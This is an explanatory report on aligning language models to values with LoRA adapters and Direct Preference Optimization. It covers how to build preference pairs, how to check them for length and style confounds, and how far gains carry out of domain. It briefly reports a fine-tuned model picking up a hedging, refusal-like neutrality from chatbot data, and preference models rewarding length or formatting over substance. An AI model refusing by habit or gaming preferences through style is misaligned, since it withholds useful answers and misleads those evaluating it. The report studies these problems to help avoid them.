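# Lightweight fine-tuning for value alignment with LoRA and Direct Preference Optimization, and how far the gains carry out of domain

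## What is being changed, and what counts as out of domain

Value alignment of a language model means changing it so that its answers and choices follow a stated set of values or preferences. Once a model has learned to write, developers align it by training it further on examples. Adjusting all of a large model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, takes a lot of computing power. Two techniques reduce the computation needed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and is simpler than earlier methods that used such pairs.

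A model may improve on questions like those in its training data and behave as before everywhere else. A test is in domain if its items are new but come from the same process as the training data. It is out of domain if its items differ from the training data in a specified way, such as topic, language, culture or kind of behaviour. The generalization gap is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score.

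### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of any complete answer, including one that a person wrote, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

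Suppose the prompt is "I promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and now I have a concert ticket. What should I do?" and the answer is "Help your friend". If the three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.08. For answers of normal length these products become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the answer's log-likelihood:

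$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. The example's log-likelihood is about −2.5. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more probable answers. Each extra token usually lowers the sum, so comparing two answers by log-likelihood partly compares their lengths, unless the evaluator corrects for length.

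### From pretraining to preference training

Training changes these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it good at following instructions, because predicting text is a different task.

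Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model learns to reproduce example answers, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity to minimize as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is the average log-likelihood of the example answers with its sign reversed. SFT data contain answers to imitate and no answers to avoid. Preference training adds that contrast through preference pairs, each of which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected.

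The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that gives each answer a numerical score $r$. They usually assume that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and returns one half when the scores are equal. The language model, called the policy in this literature, then generates answers and is trained towards those that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the starting model. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, so a larger $\beta$ permits less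 movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into strange text that scores well. DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.

### Three things that papers call values

Papers on value alignment use the word "values" for moral and life values, for stances on public questions, and for qualities of an answer.

The standard account of life values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines them as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person and guide how people live. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided his original ten values into 19 and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. Keeping promises fits the value they call benevolence–dependability, which they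 define as "being a reliable and trustworthy member of the ingroup". They introduced it tentatively because earlier data gave little sign that it was separate from caring for others, but their new data supported all 19 distinctions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, train one LoRA adapter per Schwartz value with DPO and examine the advice the model writes.

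Life values matter most when they conflict. Schwartz (2022) describes behaviour as the outcome of trade-offs among the values relevant to a situation, so a question reveals little about loyalty, comfort or ambition if all three favour the same answer. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found value conflicts in a quarter of the requests for personal advice.

A stance is narrower. It is the position an answer takes on one topic. Bhatia and colleagues asked their models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. They treat a model's average stance on a topic as its value on that topic, but stances and values are less closely linked than this suggests. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about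 order in society tended to see immigration as harmful, while concern for their own safety did not predict their view of immigration. A stance can therefore reflect one value and be unrelated to a closely related one. It can also reflect no value at all. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. They think the likely cause is that the chatbot in those conversations, GPT-3.5, tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals. The model may therefore have learned a habit of hedging rather than a view about immigration.

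*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "value" differently, for seven qualities of an answer on which chatbot users had stated preferences: creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. These are reasonable things to want from an assistant, but most have little to do with how to live. Suppose the user with the concert ticket wants creative and fluent answers. One answer suggests a way to load the van early and still catch the second half of the concert. Another supplies a charming but untrue excuse to give the friend. Both could get full marks for creativity and fluency, but only the first keeps the promise, and training that raises those scores does not push the model towards it. Safety is closer to morality, but most safety checks would allow a white lie to a friend.

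### Five distances from the training data

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, notes that success on data from the training distribution often doesn't predict success on harder kinds of generalization. It separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from label shift, where the right output for an input changes. Both can occur in tests of values.

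In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three open models, each with seven to eight billion weights, to rate statements from 1 to 6 by how strongly they motivate the model's actions. The statements for dependability included "keeping promises to friends", so the experiment can be used to trace promise-keeping beyond the training data. In the training data, every statement for the target value received a low rating and all others kept the model's original rating, so successful training on dependability would make a model give promises less weight. The researchers used LoRA with SFT, not DPO.

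The test closest to the training data uses new items from the same source, here dependability statements that Nie and colleagues had held back. Ratings fell by 2.12 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 1.54 in Qwen3 8B and 1.74 in Falcon3 7B. The effect of training therefore carried over to statements the models had not seen, but the task, the question wording and the people who wrote the statements stayed the same.

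The next step out of domain is to new people. The question about the concert can stay the same while the person asking changes from someone who puts loyalty first to someone who puts independence first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 value profiles, which they picked from a survey of 959 Americans to be as different from one another as possible. The gains varied with a person's priorities, and an average over all users would hide that variation. Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards.

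A test can also keep the format and change the topic or the dataset. The model still gives ratings from 1 to 6, but the statements now concern promises to customers or lenders, or come from Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three items for dependability. Changing the topic can change the value being tested without anyone noticing. Schwartz and colleagues limit dependability to the ingroup and place formal obligations under another value, conformity to rules. A model that learned to keep its word to friends but ignores a contract may therefore have generalized as the definition of dependability implies.

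A new language or culture changes the inputs and may change the right answer. When a question sets a promise to a cousin against a duty to an employer, how much the promise should weigh may differ between societies. Where it does, the original label is wrong. Even a carefully translated question can measure something other than what was intended. In an older Schwartz survey, an item about health was meant to measure security, but in 45% of 255 samples it fell in a distant part of Schwartz's circle of values. A drop in score in a new language can therefore come from the model, the translation, or an answer key that does not fit the culture.

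The farthest of the five distances is a new kind of behaviour, such as acting where training asked only for ratings. Nie and colleagues took two steps in this direction, first giving the models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On 500 posts about dependability, the probability of the verdicts moved in the expected direction by 5.4 percentage points in Llama, 16.4 in Qwen and 1.3 in Falcon. Although the format was new, many of the posts are about whether someone let a friend down, and Nie and colleagues credit the consistent direction to this close match with the training statements.

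They then had models play text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which counts broken promises among other violations. For these games, they trained the models on profiles that set several values at once. One profile, meant to reduce moral violations, set dependability to 5 out of 6 and changed five other values. On a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100, broken promises went from 64 to 66 in Llama, from 60 to 52 in Qwen and from 83 to 71 in Falcon. Each of these changes is smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs, so they are weak evidence of any effect on promises. The largest change, from 64 to 106 in Llama, came from a profile that raised power and achievement and lowered conformity to rules but left dependability unchanged.

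These distances do not have a strict order. The games changed the topic, format and behaviour together, so a failure there would not show which change was responsible. The term "out of domain" is informative only alongside an explanation of how the data differ.

### Ranking, writing and acting

Evaluations also differ in whether the model must rank given answers correctly, write answers that express the value, or act on the value in new settings. A gain in one of these does not guarantee a gain in the others.

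In a ranking test, the evaluator supplies two answers and checks whether the model scores the preferred one higher. Suppose the answer that keeps the promise has a log-likelihood of −40 and the answer that breaks it has −45. The model passes, because the difference of 5 makes the first answer about 150 times as probable as the second. But the chance that the model would write the first answer word for word is about four in a billion billion. It would almost certainly write something else, and the test doesn't measure what that would be. The Reddit verdicts of Nie and colleagues also count as ranking, because the scores came from the probabilities of three fixed labels and the models wrote nothing.

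A writing test lets the model answer freely, and a person or another model judges whether the text expresses the value. This is closer to ordinary use, but the result also depends on the judge. The model is still giving advice, in response to a question that points out the promise.

In an acting test, the model has to choose what to do, often while pursuing some other goal. Nie and colleagues prompted the model to collect achievements in a game, without mentioning ethics. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use short scenarios in which two values favor different actions. They train a model on one value with DPO or SFT, then measure how its choices shift on other values. If the trained value were promise-keeping, such a test could show whether the model also became more honest or only more rigid about rules.

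Studies of models without such training give a reason to expect the results to diverge. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the stated values of six language models with their value-informed actions and found poor agreement, which varied by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch across 4,941 scenarios, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. The "action" in that study is dialogue the model generates, which this report counts as writing, so the mismatch is between a statement of values and a conversation that should reflect them, and involves no choice with consequences.

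## Preparing examples that teach a value

A developer who wants a model to give promises more weight has to turn that aim into preference pairs. This means deciding which value to teach and whose version of it, which prompts involve it, who writes the two answers, and who checks the label that marks one of them as preferred.

### The value and the prompts

Two annotators can interpret a word such as "loyalty" differently, so a written rule is a safer guide for labelling. A rule for promise-keeping might be, "If someone has given their word to a friend or relative, the better answer advises them to keep it, unless that would cause serious harm." The limit to friends and relatives follows Schwartz's definition of dependability. The exception for harm is the developer's choice, and other people might choose a different one.

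It therefore matters whose judgement the labels represent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) criticizes the use of "generic" human feedback because pooling it treats views shaped by the annotators' particular circumstances as universal. PRISM instead records who gave each rating. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PRISM covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and answers from 21 models. A developer with a smaller budget can at least record who labelled each pair and keep the disagreements, which may show where the written rule is unclear or where people hold different values.

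The prompts have to call for a judgement. Bhatia and colleagues found that many of PRISM's 8,100 prompts did not, such as "What is the current immigration rate?" To build their test set, they had GPT-4o rephrase statements as questions, grouped the questions into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, and kept the 11 topics with clear disagreement about values. GPT-4o then removed questions that did not raise a value-based issue with several perspectives, and the researchers drew 50 of the remaining questions from each topic.

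Their training prompts, taken from general preference datasets, include some that this filter might have removed. One is a question about the major debates over reproductive rights in the United States. Its two answers slant a factual overview in opposite directions, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to slant facts as well as to take a position.

For life values, the prompt also needs a conflict, because it is hard to write a sensible rejected answer to "Should I keep my promises?" The prompt about the friend's move and the concert ticket works better because it gives a reason to break the promise.

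### One pair, written twice

Here are two versions of a preference pair for the prompt "I promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and now I have a concert ticket. What should I do?"

| Version | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | What a lovely problem to have! It's completely understandable that you feel torn. That said, your friend is counting on you, and a promise like this is worth keeping. You could offer the ticket to someone else, or ask whether you can load the van early so that you still catch part of the show. I hope you both have a great Saturday! | Go to the concert. Your friend can find someone else. |
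| Rewritten | I'd help your friend move. You gave your word, and your friend has planned the day around it. Sell the ticket today, and tell your friend you'll be there on Saturday. | I'd go to the concert. You have the ticket, and a night like this may not come round again. Message your friend today, and say you can't be there on Saturday. |

In the first draft, the preferred answer keeps the promise, but it is also longer (63 words against 10), warmer and more polite, and it offers practical options. The label doesn't show which of these differences made it better. A model could fit many pairs like this one by writing longer and friendlier answers to everything. It would then do well on held-out pairs from the same source without having learned anything about promises.

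In the rewritten version, both answers are three sentences and 31 words long. Each recommends a course of action, gives a reason and suggests what to do today. A sensible person might give the rejected answer, so the pair doesn't simply reward better advice. That answer is also honest with the friend. If it suggested making up an excuse, the model could learn to avoid lies without learning to give weight to promises.

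The preferred answer still differs in one unwanted way, which is that it gives up a night out. A model trained only on pairs like this might learn to advise against having fun. Rewriting this pair can't fix that, so the remedy is to add pairs in which keeping a promise means going out. For example, someone who has promised to take a friend to a concert is then offered overtime.

### How much style affects preferences

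Real preference data often have the problems of the first draft. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis, even when the information is no better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. They also tended to be weaker on the qualities that matter most for safety, so training on those preferences could have made the answers more dangerous.

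The effect is sometimes small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and markers of politeness were almost equally common in both. A preference for length can also be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want thorough explanations, which take more words. That is a good reason to tolerate some difference in length in data meant to teach helpfulness, but it hardly applies to promise-keeping, since a short answer can honour a promise as well as a long one.

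An average across a whole dataset can hide a length difference within one group of users. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers in its dataset had similar lengths overall, but the preferred answers for one group of simulated users, AI professors, were clearly longer. A developer teaching several values should therefore compare lengths separately for each value and each group of users.

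Some methods try to correct for length during training, for example by subtracting a penalty from the scores of long answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two such corrections and found that they shortened answers only to a limited extent. Writing balanced pairs removes the problem before training and also works for tone and politeness, which a length penalty does not correct.

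### How training data change a model's stances

Preference training teaches a model little about values if the two answers in a pair express much the same value. To test how much this matters, Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They gave each model SFT on either WildChat, with about 256,000 training examples from real conversations, or Alpaca, with about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

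The researchers then ran preference training on about 61,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two widely used datasets. They compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common way to carry out RLHF, and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). SimPO trains directly on the pairs, as DPO does, but needs no reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model against which DPO measures change. It compares the two answers' average log-likelihoods per token and trains the model toward a fixed gap between them. The researchers updated all the models' weights, so their results may not hold exactly for LoRA.

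To track the models' stances, the researchers saved copies of each model during training and had every copy answer each test question five times. GPT-4o gave each answer a probability for each of three stance labels, and they averaged these probabilities over all answers on a topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

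They computed two measures of change from these averages. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a phase of training. If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On abortion, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.73, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.10 and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts roughly match the stances in the training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, although neither dataset was meant to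 teach values.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from 2026, reports a similar result for a much larger system. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the production models on a range of safety tests. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini. Still, when someone fine-tunes an existing chat model, it probably already has values from its earlier SFT. Removing unwanted examples from the SFT data may not prevent this, because Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* found that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

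Preference training on the standard datasets added less. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of all three algorithms minimal, but that understates some of their own results, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20.

Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair usually took almost the same stance and differed mainly in wordiness, tone or writing style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model, answer 9,453 prompts twice, once with instructions to support a given value and once with instructions to oppose it. They then made two versions of the dataset from the same text, one with the supporting answers marked as preferred and one with the labels reversed.

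With these pairs, DPO had large effects. In the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, it raised support for immigration by 0.53, or opposition by 0.46 with the labels reversed. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen model with the same SFT data, the size of the change depended more on its direction. Support for progressive economic policy rose by 0.75 with supporting answers preferred, but opposition rose by only 0.23 with the labels reversed. On the death penalty, opposition rose more than support, by 0.50 compared with 0.16. This fits the researchers' view that DPO more easily strengthens a stance the model already leans toward. The training pairs and the test questions covered the same 11 topics, so these results provide little evidence about whether the changes carry over to new ones.

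On the same pairs, SimPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.15, and PPO left it almost unchanged. The researchers attribute these results to the algorithms, since PPO penalizes movement away from the starting model and SimPO changes the model little once the gap between two answers reaches its target. However, the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from that setting.

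The finding that PPO preserves stances also depends on the earlier SFT. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 when opposing answers were preferred, compared with 0.31 for DPO. The published tables give identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, almost certainly by mistake, so it is unclear which model these numbers describe. The evidence for the effect of the difference in values is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the three algorithms.

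### Who writes the answers

Answers are on-policy if the model in training, or a recent version of it, wrote them, and off-policy if they come from people or other models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that generating and labelling new answers throughout training can be expensive. A cheaper option is to generate one batch before training and mix it with existing data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) shows the basic procedure, in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a small ranking model, PairRM, picks the better one.

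The evidence on which source works better is mixed. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own answers and then on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. Training on its own answers improved results in 10 of 14 settings. Training on aya's answers never gained more than 1.7 points, and the change was often close to zero or slightly negative. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used answers from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Those answers worked better than self-generated ones for Mistral-Base, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions.

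*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found evidence that on-policy answers help mostly in tasks where an answer is right or wrong, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Advice about a promise is closer to the open-ended kind. None of these comparisons measured values, so they give only a weak reason to prefer self-generated answers when fine-tuning a chat model.

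Self-generated pairs also have a drawback for teaching values. Two answers from the same model often take the same side, in which case choosing between them rewards something other than the value. A developer can avoid this by giving the model opposite instructions when generating the answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did with Qwen, and leaving those instructions out of the training prompts. The answers then differ in the value but stay fairly close to the model's own way of writing.

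Answers that are very unlike the model's own may be hard to learn from. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, argues that DPO's training signal vanishes if the starting model would almost never write the preferred answer. That cannot be true at the first step, when the trained model and its reference model are identical, because DPO depends only on the change between them. But preferred answers can still be rare after training. If one in ten thousand of a model's answers recommends keeping the promise, making such answers a hundred times more probable raises that to only one in a hundred. Sampling answers before training would reveal this problem, and SFT on a few good examples could then precede DPO.

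### Who assigns the labels

People labeled HH-RLHF, while an AI model labeled UltraFeedback, which is cheaper at scale. *TaP* (2025) found that, on 300 pairs, human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, people and models agreed up to 90.33% of the time, and models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But the annotators judged which answer was better overall rather than applying a rule about a particular value. High agreement between models can also come from a shared bias.

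*Judging the Judges* (2026) found such a bias when it compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, which formats text with headings and bullet points. Four of five model judges almost always preferred markdown, whereas human readers chose it 57% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two readers and 30 pairs, but the gap is large.

The order of the answers can also affect which one the model prefers. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement between model and human labels rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the answer people preferred moved from first place to second. A simple safeguard is to ask the model twice, reversing the order the second time, and send the pair to a person if the model's choice changes.

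Labelling models also need clear instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its labelling models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight example pairs. For promise-keeping, the guidelines would contain the written rule, and the examples should include some where the shorter or blunter answer is better. When a developer has written each pair with an intended label, the labeller only has to confirm that the text matches it.

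### Checks before training

In a blind human audit, people judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the labels or knowing which answer came from which source. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a pattern, although it checked labels for violations of a rubric, not preferences. Six annotators divided 90 items so that two people judged each one, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of a model. Agreement was 86.7%. Because some agreement happens by chance, they also reported Cohen's kappa:

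$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.71 implies that they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. For preference pairs, the auditors should say which answer gives more weight to the promise, with "no difference" as an option. They should then say separately which answer is more polite and which is better written. If the preferred answer usually wins on those questions too, the pairs need rewriting.

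A length-only classifier guesses the preferred answer from the two answers' lengths. The simplest version always picks the longer one. With 1,000 pairs and no link between length and preference, it should be right about 47% to 53% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, a model could fit much of the data by learning to write longer answers. Rewriting the concert pair so that both answers have the same number of words keeps it from adding to that figure. The same test works with counts of exclamation marks, apologies or bullet points.

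If a model assigned the labels, a related measure shows whether length affected its choices. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs whose better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs whose better answer is shorter. A judge with 90% accuracy on the first group and 60% on the second would have a length bias of 30 points. This measure requires a sample with trusted human labels, which the blind audit can supply. To find confounds that nobody thought to test for, a developer can use the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. If "prefer the warmer answer" appears in the list, warmth is another confound.

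The remaining check is a count of the pairs whose answers really differ in the value. Bhatia and colleagues measured this difference as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \left(p_s(y_w) - p_s(y_l)\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the three stances $s$, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. For promise-keeping, the stances could be "keep the promise", "no clear advice" and "break the promise". If a classifier gives these stances probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the preferred answer, and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for the rejected one, the distance is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. If both answers recommend keeping the promise, and the rejected answer's probabilities are instead 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the distance is only 0.14. If 9,000 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 are like this second pair, only about 1,000 pairs are examples of the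 value, and the rest mostly teach style.

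## Training a small part of the weights with LoRA

Once the preference pairs are ready, a developer chooses which of the model's weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while LoRA trains only the adapter, so a single graphics card is enough for a model with 7 billion weights. The savings in hardware would not be worthwhile if LoRA kept a new value from spreading beyond the training topics, but most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning don't measure that spread.

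### How the method works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers $z$ that represents the token in its context, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and passes on the result. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. They left $W$ as it was and added a second term:

$$h = Wz + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAz$$

The output is $h$. If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which make up the adapter. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $d$ and $k$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the added term.

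With rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For example:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\6 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower row is twice the upper one, so this addition always moves the output along the direction (1, 2), by an amount that depends on the input. A rank-16 adapter is a sum of 16 such terms, so it can move the output of each matrix along 16 independent directions.

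Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The addition is then zero, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Zeros in both matrices would not work. Let $G$ be the gradient for the whole matrix, which gives the effect on the training loss of a small change in each entry. The gradients for the two parts are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

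If $A$ and $B$ both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would change. With only $B$ at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and $A$ begins to change at the second step.

### Counting the trained weights

An adapter for one matrix has $r(d + k)$ weights, compared with $dk$ in the matrix itself. In LLaMA-2 7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights and 32 layers, each layer has four attention matrices, which control how a token's representation draws on earlier tokens. Three of them, called query, key and value, are often the ones that developers adapt. (The value matrix has nothing to do with moral values.) Each has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so a rank-16 adapter on all three has

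$$32 \times 3 \times 16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 12{,}582{,}912$$

weights, about 0.19% of the model. Each layer also has three larger feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Including them and the remaining attention matrix raises the count considerably, especially at high rank.

| Matrices adapted | Rank | Trained weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 16 | 12.6 million | 0.19% |
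| All seven per layer | 16 | 40 million | 0.6% |
| All seven per layer | 256 | 640 million | 9.5% |

### What this saves

LoRA mainly saves memory. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, keeps running averages of each trained weight's gradient and squared gradient. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) cites the memory these averages take up as a key motivation for LoRA. Together with the gradient itself, that is three extra numbers per trained weight. At four bytes each, they take up about 81 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2 7B and 0.15 gigabytes for the smallest adapter in the table. Both methods also need 13.5 gigabytes for the model itself, at two bytes per weight, and working memory for the text in each batch.

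Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapter took 35 megabytes to store, so a hundred customized models needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Such savings make it practical to keep a separate adapter for each Schwartz value, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do.

LoRA also needs only slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, because it never computes the gradient for the large frozen matrix. This reduction doesn't always make training faster. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speedup on GPT-3, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning with standard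 software and a fixed batch size.

### Merging the adapter or switching it off

After training, a developer can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ and store the sum. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and subtracting the same product recovers $W$. The developer can also keep the adapter separate, so that one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters.

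A separate adapter is especially useful for DPO, which needs each answer's log-likelihood under both the model being trained and the reference model. With full fine-tuning, the developer must keep a second copy of the model in memory or compute the reference values beforehand. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the program can compute the log-likelihood with the adapter on for the model being trained and off for the reference model. For LLaMA-2 7B, this saves the 13.5 gigabytes of memory a second copy would take.

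Switching off the adapter gives the right reference model only if DPO started from the frozen model. If a developer trains an adapter with SFT on good advice about promises and then continues training the same adapter with DPO, switching it off gives the model from before SFT, but the reference should be the model after SFT. The developer can keep a frozen copy of the SFT adapter for the reference, or merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter with DPO. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran DPO in two stages and used the adapter from the end of stage 1 as the reference for stage 2.

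### Choosing the settings

A small rank can be enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They didn't expect a small rank to work for every task, and suggested that adapting a model to a language absent from its pretraining might need a much higher one.

Biderman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 2r$, while Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$ at every rank and could not improve on it. The two rules give the same value at rank 16 but different values at higher ranks. In a test on programming data at rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that $\alpha = 512$ worked much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried.

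Researchers agree more about which layers to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but both later studies found this worse than adapting the feed-forward matrices. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference. When Thinking Machines compared adapters of similar size in Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward adapter, with 240 million weights, learned better than the attention-only adapter, with 250 million. The 12.6-million-weight adapter is therefore a lightweight choice but probably not the best one.

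LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about ten times higher in both studies, and Thinking Machines suggests about fifteen times higher for runs of under 100 steps, based on anecdotal evidence. Neither study tested DPO, so a developer should treat these figures as a starting point and try several rates.

### Does LoRA learn less?

A method learns less if it produces a smaller gain on the task it trains for. A model trained to keep promises would then show a weaker preference for keeping them on held-out pairs from the same source.

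Biderman and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics tasks. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied LoRA to all seven weight matrices in each layer, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. One set of runs trained on instructions and answers, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. Another continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens.

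On a test of 164 programming problems, instruction training with LoRA gave success rates of 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning, with 62.4% against 64.2%. The gaps were larger in continued pretraining, even at rank 256. In mathematics, for example, LoRA scored 20.3% and full fine-tuning 29.3%. But on a broad mix of instructions and conversations, which is closer to the data used for value alignment, low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

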